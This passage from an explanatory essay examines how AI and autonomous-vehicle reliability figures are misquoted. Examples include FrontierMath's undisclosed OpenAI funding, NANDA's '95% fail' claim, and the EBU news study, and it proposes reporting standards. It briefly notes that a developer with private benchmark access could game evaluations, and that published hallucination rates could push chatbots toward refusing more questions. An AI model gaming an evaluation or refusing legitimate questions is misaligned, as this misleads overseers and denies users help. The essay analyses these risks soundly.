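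The same choice between lenient and strict measures affects time horizons, the length of task that an agent can complete at a given success rate. If the risk of failure is constant, the horizon at success rate s is the 50% horizon multiplied by ln(s) / ln(0.5). The agent in the earlier example, whose horizon is three hours at 50% and about an hour at 80%, would therefore have a horizon of less than three minutes at 99%.

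A developer who quotes three hours and a critic who quotes three minutes would find the same rate of progress because, on this assumption, doubling one horizon doubles the other. The 50% horizon is useful for tracking progress, and for work that someone will check and can easily repeat. An employer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs a horizon at 80%, 99% or higher, depending on how serious a failure would be.

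### FrontierMath and OpenAI

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. Fortune (2025) reports that earlier models such as GPT-4 had scored less than 2%. The research institute Epoch AI created the benchmark, and the public did not know until the day of the announcement that OpenAI had paid for it.

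A contractor for Epoch AI complained about this in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding either. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still preparing for independent tests.

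Epoch AI said its contract required OpenAI's permission before it could reveal the company's involvement, and that it received permission shortly before the o3 announcement. But it acknowledged that the contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI apologised in a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* and said the institute should have negotiated harder for openness. Besiroglu added that OpenAI had agreed, only verbally, not to train models on the problems.

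Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote on Twitter that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor, o1. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought the 25% score was legitimate but said the institute could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch AI published its results for the released version of o3 in April 2025. The model scored about 10%. With roughly 300 problems, chance could move such a score by about 3 points in either direction, far less than the 15-point gap.

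The tests also differed in other ways. According to Dataconomy, OpenAI's research chief said the higher score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model did much more computing before it answered. The released version was also a different model, tuned for use in products. OpenAI had also published a lower score, which matched Epoch AI's result, but the 25% figure attracted more attention.

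OpenAI's smaller o3-mini model showed a similar gap. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that OpenAI reported 32% on the first attempt when the model could use a programming tool, while Epoch AI got 11% with its own agent program. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better agent program or more computing power, and that the two tests might have covered different sets of problems.

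These gaps don't show that OpenAI trained its models on FrontierMath. If it had trained o3 on most of the solutions, the released version would probably have scored well above 10%, so Epoch AI's result is weak evidence against cheating. Branford and Kraft write that behaviour like the FrontierMath deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation", which goes further than the evidence supports. But a developer with private access to a benchmark can use it to choose between versions of a model without training on it. Readers needed to know about that access to judge the score.

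Epoch AI now discloses OpenAI's funding and exclusive access next to the benchmark's results. In June 2026 it also released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Errors on that scale can change the scores of every model tested.

Epoch AI launched a newer benchmark, made up of unsolved problems, in July 2026. *About FrontierMath* specifies that models can use a programming tool, a command line and web search, and can produce up to one million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt on this benchmark. Epoch AI also sells access to the programs that check solutions, and promises in *FrontierMath* to offer access on equal terms and not exclusively to any one company.

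## Failure rates quoted against AI

Critics of AI have misused failure rates much as companies have misused success rates. Many of the best-known figures come from published tests with clear limits. They became misleading when people left out the limits and quoted them as AI's normal failure rate.

### "95% of AI pilots fail"

In August 2025 news outlets reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide* by Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), who worked with NANDA, a project that came out of MIT and develops infrastructure for AI agents. They interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. The report's summary states that "95% of organizations are getting zero return", but one of its charts shows something different.

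| Type of tool | Organisations that investigated it | Piloted it | Successfully implemented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Task-specific tools | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The 95% failure rate seems to count every organisation except the 5% that succeeded with a task-specific tool, including the 80% that never piloted one. Among those that did pilot one, a quarter succeeded. The rate also does not reflect the 40% of organisations that had successfully implemented a general chatbot.

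Challapally and colleagues describe the 5% in several ways, including as the share of pilots "extracting millions in value" and as the share of organisations whose tools reached production. Estrada (2025) reported it in Fortune as the share of pilot programmes that achieved rapid revenue growth. These are different outcomes, and a single chart can't support all of them.

The note under the chart defines success as a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, as reported by users or executives. According to the appendix, success means deployment beyond the pilot phase with measurable indicators, and the researchers measured returns six months after the pilot. Under the chart's definition, a tool that only broke even would count as a failure.

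The sample was also small. If the chart covers the 52 organisations in the interviews, 5% is two or three organisations. With three successes, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 1% to 16% if all 52 are counted, and about 6% to 61% if only the 11 or so that ran a pilot are counted.

Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, pointed out most of these problems but overcorrected by concluding that a quarter of custom AI applications "rapidly turn a profit". Success in the report could mean higher productivity without any profit, and the chart seems to count organisations, not applications, so a company with nine failed pilots and one successful one would count as a success. The researchers asked in interviews how many pilots each organisation had launched and how many it had deployed at scale. The answers would have given a failure rate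 per pilot, but the report doesn't include one.

The report also promotes its authors' project, NANDA. It attributes most failures to tools that don't learn or remember, recommends AI agents that do, and names NANDA as part of the infrastructure for such agents. According to Wiblin, all four authors were developing or selling agent technology. NANDA's name is on the cover, but the report doesn't discuss this interest as a possible source of bias.

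Another recommendation, to buy AI tools instead of building them, has weak support. Challapally and colleagues say that projects with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for internal projects. But they also say they lack precise data on the total number of projects, which they would need to calculate either rate. Their table is headed "% of Deployments", and its two figures add up to about 100%. It may therefore show how successful deployments were divided between the two approaches, not how often each approach succeeded.

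The best defence of the paper is that it disclosed many of its limits. It called its findings preliminary and its chart "directionally accurate", and warned that six months might be too short to judge complex systems. The chart also gives readers the numbers they need to correct the headline.

The NANDA report also did not compare AI with other software. The blogger Goedecke argues that about 95% of difficult corporate IT projects fail, so the AI figure is not unusual. That would be a useful baseline if it were well supported, but it needs the same checks as NANDA's figure.

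### What McKinsey found in 2026

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a larger and more recent survey, reports less extreme results. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people for it in May and June 2026.

- 80% of those who used AI in their own work said it had made them more productive.
- 37% of respondents said AI had contributed to their organisation's operating profit.
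- About 6% attributed at least 5% of that profit to AI and described its impact as significant.

An AI vendor could quote the first figure, and a critic could use the last to say that 94% of companies see no major benefit. McKinsey's 6% and NANDA's 5% have different thresholds, so one does not confirm the other. McKinsey's depends on AI's share of a whole organisation's profit, while NANDA's could include a tool that made one department more productive.

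McKinsey's 37% is clearly incompatible with a claim that 95% of organisations currently get nothing from AI. It doesn't mean that AI failed in the other 63%, since some may not have measured its effect. The 6% with the largest gains were twice as likely as other respondents to say their organisations had defined processes for measuring this. McKinsey relied on what respondents told it, and as a consultancy it can gain both from AI's promise and from companies' difficulty in profiting from it.

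The survey isn't entirely good news for AI companies either. The share of respondents reporting an effect on profit has not risen since McKinsey's previous survey, when it was 39% (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025), even though the share of organisations expanding AI across the business grew from 38% to 44%.

People still repeat the older 95% figure. AI Coachella Valley's business brief *MIT Study Finds 95% of Enterprise AI Pilots Failing to Deliver ROI* (February 2026) attributes it to 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. Those sample sizes match Fortune's article but not the MIT report. The research ended in June 2025, so the figure can't cover pilots started later.

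### "AI misrepresents the news 45% of the time"

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on a much more careful study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists then graded 2,709 answers, without knowing which assistant had produced them, for problems with accuracy, sourcing, context, added opinions, and the separation of opinion from fact. An accuracy issue counted as "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader.

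The study found that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. The Sofia Globe reported this under a headline that AI assistants "misrepresent news content 45% of the time", but the 45% also includes answers whose main fault was a missing link to a source.

| What the figure counts | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any issue, including minor ones | 81% |
| At least one significant issue | 45% |
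| At least one significant issue, excluding Gemini | About 34% |
| A significant sourcing issue | 31% |
| A significant accuracy issue, including inaccurate quotations | 20% |
| A significant inaccuracy attributed to the broadcaster, among answers that cited it | 15% |

The last row is closest to what most people would understand by "misrepresent news content", and its figure is a third of the headline figure. Even so, one answer in five had a serious accuracy problem, which is a poor record for a source of news. The four assistants had similar rates of serious accuracy problems, from 18% to 22%. Gemini's overall rate reached 76% mainly because 72% of its answers had significant sourcing issues.

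A rule that counts any flaw as a failure produces high failure rates even when each flaw is uncommon, because each additional check adds another chance to fail, as does each additional statement in an answer. Editors may reasonably want answers that pass every check, but readers need the separate rates to know what went wrong.

The broadcasters had an interest in the result because AI assistants compete with them for audiences. In the report, the EBU cites the loss of traffic to news sites, asks for more control over how assistants use publishers' content, and calls on regulators to act. Its journalists also judged how well the assistants treated their own employers' work.

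The best defence of the EBU study is its published method, parts of which favoured the assistants. The EBU took the questions from real audience searches, chose them without regard to difficulty, and states that it did not try to force mistakes. Because it chose them well in advance, it probably included fewer fast-changing stories, which assistants handle badly. Broadcasters that normally block AI assistants from their websites removed those blocks for the test. Their project teams also rechecked every issue that a journalist had marked as significant, which would tend to lower the number of significant issues counted.

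The wording of the prompts may have had the opposite effect. Each prompt asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible. Most people don't ask for news that way, and the instruction gave assistants more chances to misattribute something to a broadcaster.

The study has no human baseline. The EBU concedes that all news organisations sometimes make such errors, but argues that they have procedures for correcting them. Researchers could find out how much worse the assistants are by having the same journalists assess an unlabelled mix of AI answers and short news summaries written by people. The human summaries might do badly too, as many university press releases did.

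The assistants were already improving when the EBU ran the study. In the BBC's own data, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025. The difference is too large to be chance, although the method changed slightly. The improvement came despite a switch from paid to free versions of three of the four assistants. The fall in accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, could be chance.

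By the time the EBU published its results in October 2025, OpenAI had replaced the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. Yet Dataconomy presented the 45% figure as "new research" in April 2026, about ten months after the broadcasters had collected the answers. When it released the study, the EBU said it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly. The 45% figure covers free assistants as they were in May and June 2025, so it can't be used to estimate how often current ones fail.

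### NewsGuard's false-claim audits

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tests chatbots with prompts designed to make them repeat false claims. Its August 2025 audit, *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, used ten false claims and ten chatbots. For each claim, NewsGuard used one neutral prompt, one that assumed the claim was true, and one written as if by someone who wanted to spread it.

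The chatbots repeated the false claim in 35% of their responses, up from 18% a year earlier. The EBU quotes NewsGuard's finding that the chatbots had also stopped declining to answer, so part of the increase may come from questions they would previously have declined.

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Corrected the false claim | 51% | 65% |
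| Repeated it, as a share of prompts answered | 26% | 35% |

The rate of false answers nearly doubled, as the title says, but the rate of corrections also rose. Among the prompts that chatbots answered, the false share grew by about a third. This smaller rise is the better measure of how much less reliable the answers became, although the near doubling better measures how much more false information the chatbots produced in the test.

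NewsGuard sells data about false claims to AI companies, so a high failure rate may help it find customers. Its tests are still useful because people try to spread false claims with chatbots, and developers need to know whether their products will help. But 35% isn't the share of all chatbot answers that are false, because few ordinary requests involve a false claim that is spreading online, and even fewer come from someone who wants help spreading it. Each audit also uses only ten claims, so a different ten could produce a noticeably different rate.

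### "Agents fail 70% of office tasks"

The claim that AI agents fail at 70% of office work comes from *TheAgentCompany*, a benchmark published in December 2024 by a team led from Carnegie Mellon University. *TheAgentCompany* simulates a software company with its own websites, files and chat system, and gives agents 175 tasks in areas such as programming, finance and personnel. At first, the best agent completed 24% of the tasks. By mid-2025 the best score was about 30%, from an agent using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led to headlines that agents fail at about 70% of office tasks.

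The 70% was the failure rate of the best agent, so a critic could have quoted worse figures for the others. But a task counted as a failure if the agent missed any part of it. With partial credit, the same agent scored about 39% instead of about 30%. An employee who did most of a task and asked a colleague about the rest would also fail under the stricter rule. That rule suits work that nobody will check, while partial credit is a better guide to how much time an agent might save.

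The researchers wrote that the tasks were relatively straightforward, because a program had to be able to grade them. They also acknowledged having no human baseline. Professionals would probably have scored far above 30%, but since none were tested, nobody knows how many of the failures came from confusing instructions or faults in the simulated office.

The best agent's 30% success rate has a confidence interval of about 24% to 38%, which reflects only the uncertainty from testing on 175 tasks. It doesn't account for differences between this simulated company and real offices, or for AI progress since mid-2025. Models have gained tens of points on many other benchmarks since then, so the 70% failure rate is now out of date.

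### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers gave the models larger and larger puzzles and found that accuracy collapsed to zero beyond a certain size. Many commentators took this as proof that such models can't really reason. Apple was behind in generative AI and stood to gain if its competitors' models looked weak, though that doesn't make the experiment wrong.

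One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks requires at least 2^n − 1 moves. The models had to list every move, and one wrong move made the whole answer wrong.

This kind of scoring can make a small, constant error rate look like a sudden collapse. The last column below shows how a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would score.

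| Disks | Moves required | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | Practically zero |

The models could write only about 64,000 tokens per answer. If a move takes ten tokens, solving the puzzle with 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, and with 13 disks about 82,000. A model could therefore fail the largest puzzles because it ran out of space. Another puzzle, which involves ferrying pairs of people across a river, has no solution when there are six or more pairs and the boat holds three people. The researchers still marked the models' answers to those versions as failures.

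Alex Lawsen made both objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that listed an AI model as co-author. The reply also reported that models could write a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Lawsen later said that it had started as a joke and contained errors of its own.

The Apple researchers' best defence is that accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi had already collapsed at around ten disks, when a full answer would still fit within the limit. They also found that giving the models the solution procedure helped little. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a July 2025 follow-up, gave each side some support. On river-crossing puzzles that had a solution, models solved some with more than 100 pairs. But they still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work through it in stages.

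The Apple paper is reasonable evidence that models from early 2025 made mistakes when they carried out long procedures without running code. It is weak evidence about what an AI product can solve when the product can write and run a program. The paper also has no human baseline, and few people could write out a thousand moves without a mistake.

### When it makes sense to look for failures

Some tests should be unrepresentative. Carmakers crash cars into barriers to see how passengers would fare, and the results aren't reported as an estimate of how often cars crash. Safety testers likewise look for prompts that make a model give dangerous advice, because a random sample of ordinary conversations might contain no such prompts.

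An average error rate can hide rare but severe failures. For example, a hospital should prefer an assistant that makes a harmless mistake in 5% of answers to one that makes mistakes in only 1% but tells one user in 100,000 to take a fatal dose of medicine. The EBU makes a similar point about news, where one false report about health or a conflict can do a lot of harm.

Tests that look for failures are also the right way to check a claim that something never happens, such as a promise that a legal research tool never hallucinates, because a single counterexample disproves it.

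An evaluator can turn the result of a stress test into an estimate for ordinary use only by taking into account how often the difficult cases occur. If h is the share of requests that resemble the stress test, the overall failure rate is:

h × failure rate on difficult requests + (1 − h) × failure rate on ordinary requests

Suppose a chatbot fails on 35% of provocative prompts and 2% of ordinary ones. If 1% of its requests are provocative, its overall failure rate is about 2.3%. If 20% are, as might happen on a platform popular with political campaigners, the rate is 8.6%. A critic who quotes 35% as the typical rate is wrong in both cases, and so is a developer who quotes 2%. Developers usually know what share of requests to their own products are provocative, while outside critics have to guess.

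## What a reporting standard should require

Readers can't tell from the headline what Tesla's sevenfold safety claim counts or leaves out, and the same is true of the 95% failure rate for AI pilots. A reporting standard could require anyone who publishes a reliability figure to publish a short record with it. The table lists 11 fields for this record, each addressing a known way to mislead people with accurate numbers.

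| Field | What to publish | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Event definition | The rule for counting a failure, and the date the publisher chose it | Narrowing the definition once failures come in |
| Exposure | Total miles, answers or tasks | Crash totals that nobody can turn into a rate |
| Version and date | The system version and the period of the data | Quoting old results about a new product |
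| Conditions and sampling | Where and how people used the system, and how the publisher chose the cases | Applying a score from academic abstracts to marketing copy |
| Runs and exclusions | How many versions, attempts and measures the publisher tried, and what it left out | Showing only the best of many results |
| Baseline | The same events, units and conditions for the comparison group | Comparing airbag crashes with tow-away crashes |
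| Uncertainty | The number of events and a confidence interval | Ranking a company first on the strength of six events |
| Severity | Separate rates for minor and serious failures | An average that hides rare disasters |
| Interests | Who paid, who provided access and what the publisher sells | Hidden funding, as with FrontierMath |
| Data access | What outsiders can check, and how | Claims that nobody can recalculate |
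| Corrections | A dated list of changes to the figure or method | Ratios that change without explanation |

The standard should require companies to report when they defined failure, because a company that does so after seeing its results can pick the definition that suits it. Suppose a product is no better than its rival, and the company compares them on 20 independent measures. If each measure has a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing a significant advantage for the product, the chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40%. If the company had to name its main measure in advance, the chance of a false advantage on that measure would be 2.5%.

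### The RAVE checklist for crash studies

The most detailed guidance on comparing driverless cars with human drivers is *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025). RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation. The checklist divides its 15 recommendations into 43 items. It labels 28 "required" and 15 "recommended", but "required" means only that researchers should follow the item if it applies and the data allow.

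Some required items address errors that researchers have made. A study must use the same units, such as crashed vehicles, for both groups it compares. It must account for differences in which crashes get reported, and describe its methods in enough detail for others to repeat them. Researchers who use minor crashes to draw conclusions about serious ones must discuss the limits of doing so, since the two can have different causes.

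Another item recommends reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Scanlon and colleagues give an example with two driverless fleets. One drives 1 million miles per crash, compared with 750,000 for its human baseline, and the other drives 500,000, compared with 250,000. The first fleet has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its baseline and the second has 50% fewer, but the improvements look equal in miles per crash because both gaps are 250,000 miles. Tesla's safety figures and the rankings of California's test fleets both used miles per event.

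The checklist also recommends testing how much a result depends on judgement calls. In one study of Waymo's cars, 48% of the crashes changed the car's speed by less than 1 mph, so leaving them out would nearly halve the crash rate.

Seven of the 15 authors worked for companies that develop self-driving vehicles: four at Waymo, two at Cruise and one at Torc Robotics. The others came from universities, insurers and research institutes, and two were among the IIHS researchers who later studied Waymo's crashes. The authors reported no funding for the paper and don't present the checklist as a formal standard.

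It's hard to tell whether the industry authors weakened the checklist. One item works against their employers, because it tells researchers to underestimate the safety of driverless cars when they can't remove a bias. However, several important items are only "recommended":

- adjusting for differences in where and when the two groups drove
- identifying the system that the study evaluated
- explaining why the study left out some outcomes
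- limiting the conclusions to what the study's design can support

A company could leave out its least flattering outcomes without giving a reason and still claim to have met every item the checklist requires. The checklist also has no item on funding, conflicts of interest or advance registration. It covers only cars that need no human driver, so it doesn't directly apply to Tesla's FSD.

The advice to underestimate safety suits a company describing its own cars, but a critic arguing that the cars are dangerous would need to overestimate safety to be cautious. A record that both sides have to use should give the best estimate and a range.

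In a later paper, *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and three other Waymo employees address the lack of advance registration. They recommend that evaluators publish their human benchmarks while a fleet has still driven few miles, and state which outcomes they will study and how much driving they need for a clear result. They warn that selective reporting gets easier as data accumulate, because a company can wait for some subgroup to reach statistical significance and then publish only that result.

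The Waymo paper also recommends choosing the reporting period before the analysis. A company could reasonably justify reporting on its current software version, its most recent miles or its entire history. The paper suggests publishing results for several periods, which would also make it harder to pick the most flattering one.

The international standards body ISO has begun work on a formal standard for these studies, partly in response to the RAVE checklist.

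### Medical checklists and NIST's guidance

Medicine has a longer history of reporting checklists. STARD covers studies of how accurately a test diagnoses a disease, and *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends it to AI. Sounderajah and colleagues developed the minimum criteria in several stages, including a literature review and a survey of international experts.

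Authors fill in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* by noting where their paper reports each item. One item covers the test's intended use and how it would fit into existing work. A similar item for AI detectors would have exposed the main problem with Workado's accuracy claim. The 2015 version of STARD also has items for registration and funding, which the RAVE checklist lacks.

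For language models, the closest equivalent is NIST AI 800-2, a draft that the US standards agency NIST released on January 30, 2026, and introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST took comments until March 31, and the version available in July was still the draft. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, linked to that draft in its own guide. The NAAIMES guide doesn't cover how to interpret results, which is where many public claims go wrong.

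NIST's companion report, NIST AI 800-3, covers statistics. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend models that estimate the difficulty of each question as well as the ability of each AI system. In a simple version, if p is the chance of a correct answer:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

One statistical method gives a system a 50% chance of answering a question correctly if its ability equals the question's difficulty, and a 73% chance if its ability is 1 unit higher. NIST applied this method to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks, and reports that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current methods. Developers could use it to fill in the uncertainty field, but it can't correct for versions they tested privately and never reported.

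NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) introduces another draft, open for comment until February 22, 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI. Uplift studies measure how much better people perform a task with AI than without it, so they include the human baseline that many benchmarks lack.

### Proposals for mileage and fuller crash reports

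A better checklist wouldn't help researchers who lack the data. IIHS had mileage only for Waymo, and its president, David Harkey, said the current system wasn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*, IIHS wants NHTSA to make all companies disclose their mileage, and researchers want crash reports to use the same injury scales as other federal databases.

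Waymo supports these recommendations. It already publishes its mileage, so a mandate would require little more of it and would let outsiders calculate its rivals' crash rates. Waymo therefore has a commercial reason to support the rule, but the rule would still be useful to everyone else.

Consumer Reports (2026), a nonprofit that tests products, asked NHTSA for more complete information about crashes, but not for mileage. Companies can currently have NHTSA withhold the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for. Consumer Reports argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. Without the software version, outsiders can't check whether an update made the cars safer.

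Another gap is that companies must report a crash only after they receive notice of it. Ford's data system for its BlueCruise driver assistance was not designed to send crash data. The company learned of one fatal crash from a social media post two weeks later, and of another when federal investigators contacted it a month after the crash. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to make companies identify and report crashes whenever they have the technical ability to monitor their cars.

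If a standard required complete mileage but left crash counts incomplete, some companies could look safer than they are. Even with complete data on both, the comparison would need a fair baseline. Lin and colleagues consider crash studies that account for mileage stronger evidence than incident reports, but warn that the studies' validity depends on the human benchmark, the location and the driving conditions.

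The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association has proposed a national data repository. The repository would help outsiders calculate crash rates if companies had to submit mileage as well as crashes. Axios reported after the IIHS study that the legislation had stalled in Congress.

| Rule or proposal | What it covers | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Standing General Order | Certain crashes, without mileage | Yes, across the United States |
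| California's 2026 regulations | Mileage, system failures and other events | Yes, in California |
| RAVE checklist | Studies of driverless crash rates | No |
| STARD-AI | Studies of AI diagnostic accuracy | Not by law, but journals can require it |
| NIST's 2026 guidance | Benchmarks, statistics and uplift studies | No |
| IIHS and Consumer Reports proposals | Mileage and fuller crash reports | No, and NHTSA declined in 2026 to add mileage |
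| Industry association's repository | National data on self-driving cars | No |

### Did registration change the results of heart trials?

The best-known evidence that advance registration changes published results comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government research institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. From 2000 onwards, 2 of 25 did (8%). The 95% confidence intervals are about 37% to 75% and 1% to 26%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

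Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication but none of the earlier ones. Registration required them to name their main outcome, which made it harder to measure many outcomes and present the most successful one as the purpose of the trial. Seven of the 30 earlier papers did not specify a main outcome.

The results for other outcomes support this explanation. Of the 25 registered trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main one. If those 12 don't include the two successful trials, researchers free to choose their outcome could have reported success in 14 of the 25, or 56%, almost the same share as before 2000. Some of the 12 benefits may have been flukes. By the same calculation as for the company with 20 measures, a useless treatment tested on 24 independent outcomes has about a 46% chance of showing a significant benefit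 on at least one.

Kaplan and Irvin also considered other explanations.

- **Tougher comparisons.** New drugs might have had to compete with effective treatments instead of placebos, but the share of trials using placebos barely changed, from 60% to 64%.
- **Less industry involvement.** Companies helped fund or supplied drugs for 23 of the 25 later trials, so a lack of sponsors is an unlikely cause.
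- **Better ordinary care.** Patients in the comparison groups were receiving better treatment by 2000, which leaves less room for a new drug to help. Kaplan and Irvin accept this as a possible explanation.
- **More government oversight.** The institute was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, while researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

Another possibility is that the later trials had harder goals. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, which are easier to improve than survival. But among trials whose main outcome was death or a medical event such as a heart attack or stroke, successes fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21, so harder goals can't explain most of the decline.

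The timing of registration is a bigger problem for the study. Twelve of the 25 later trials received their first funding by 1996, before the 1997 law that created the registry. Their researchers registered them before publication but can't have done so before the trials began. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so the data can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000.

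Very large trials also commonly find no benefit. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, only 33 of 120 such trials (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome, which is well above 8% but far below 57%. Registration probably contributed to the decline, though Kaplan and Irvin's study can't show how much, and they say they can't draw a causal conclusion.

Registration also doesn't guarantee that researchers keep to their plans. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against the outcomes specified in advance. They judged that 58 needed correcting because the papers omitted planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. They sent a letter about each, and the journals published 23. A register makes such changes visible, but someone still has to look for them and journals have to act.

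Researchers follow checklists unevenly too. In Kaplan and Irvin's sample, 5 of 30 papers from before 2000 had a diagram accounting for all participants, compared with 14 of 25 afterwards. Medical guidelines had recommended such diagrams since 1996, but major journals did not start requiring them until 2004. Even after 2000, 28% of the papers had no section on the authors' financial interests. *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts* (McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor, 2022) cites evidence that checklists can make reports more complete, especially when researchers know about them.

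### Two famous claims on the same form

The table applies the minimum record to Tesla's claim that FSD is seven times safer than the average driver and to the NANDA report's claim that 95% of organisations get no return from generative AI.

| Field | Tesla's sevenfold claim | The 95% claim |
|---|---|---|
| Event definition | Published, but different for the average driver | Several conflicting definitions |
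| Exposure | Miles published | Number of pilots missing |
| Version and date | Period and hardware published | Research ended in June 2025 |
| Conditions and sampling | Road types published, but no adjustment for weather or traffic | Interviews, conference surveys and public announcements |
| Runs and exclusions | Five-second window disclosed, number of lost crashes unknown | Headline leaves out successful general chatbots and counts organisations that ran no pilot |
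| Baseline | Older cars and milder crashes | None |
| Uncertainty | No interval with the headline | Called "directionally accurate", with no interval in the headline |
| Severity | Major and minor collisions, but no separate result for deaths | A tool that breaks even counts as a failure |
| Interests | Clear, since Tesla sells FSD | NANDA named, but its interest not discussed |
| Data access | Totals by road type, but no individual crash records | Researchers asked about pilot numbers but did not publish a failure rate per pilot |
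| Corrections | Autopilot removed in November 2025, but the tow-away baseline kept | Others still repeating the claim in February 2026 |

Neither claim has a sound baseline or an interval. Tesla completes more of the form's fields, partly because it released a detailed dashboard in September 2026, but one bad entry inflated its ratio about threefold. Counting completed fields is therefore a poor way to grade a claim.

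The form is more useful for rewriting the headline. Tesla could have said that in the first ten months of 2025, cars using FSD with a supervising driver had about half as many major collisions per mile as manually driven Teslas on the same types of road. NANDA could have said that about a quarter of the organisations that piloted a task-specific AI tool reported success, in a sample that may have included only about 11 such organisations. Both sentences are less exciting than the originals, which is one reason to expect few publishers to write them voluntarily.

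### Objections to a common standard

A common standard could burden small firms. Most of the fields describe work that a firm has already done, so filling them in should cost little. But collecting enough data for a precise estimate can be very expensive, so the standard should require firms to state their uncertainty but not to reduce it. A startup that has checked 200 answers and found no errors could report that result and add that the true error rate could be as high as 1.5%.

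Companies hold much of the data that independent critics would need. If a standard prohibited figures with missing fields, a company could block criticism of its crash record by keeping its mileage secret. The standard should let critics write "unknown" for exposure, such as mileage, as long as they don't present a raw count as a rate.

Companies also argue that detailed data would reveal trade secrets. That concern is reasonable for some data, such as the exact route of every trip, which could also violate passengers' privacy. But companies can publish less sensitive versions. Waymo, for example, releases its mileage as totals for small areas on a map. In a partnership called PARTS, carmakers that account for nearly 70% of the US market pool their data on driver assistance through MITRE, an organisation that protects their identities. Scanlon and colleagues, in the Waymo paper, present this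 as a model for driverless cars, but a report on the whole industry doesn't tell buyers which company's system is safest.

Any measure in a standard can become a target. California's disengagement rate gave companies a reason to discourage test drivers from taking over, and a published hallucination rate could lead developers to make chatbots refuse more questions. Publishing related measures together, such as error and abstention rates, makes this easier to detect, but it won't stop developers from training their models to do well on the test.

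Even a complete record can draw attention away from rare disasters. A robotaxi company with an excellent crash rate might have a fault that affects only children crossing behind buses. Reporting separate rates by severity helps, but these rates are not very informative when there have been only one or two serious events. Publishers should also describe each serious failure, whatever the rate.

Finally, companies often help write the standards they will have to follow. They should be included because they know the most about their own systems, but the public should be able to see what they asked for. California's motor vehicle department recorded the industry's objections to expanding disengagement reports and gave its reasons for dropping the reports. NIST does not plan to publish the comments it received on its benchmark guidance, although they may be subject to public disclosure. Publishing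 them would let outsiders check whether companies had argued for weaker requirements.

### A proposal for scaling the duties

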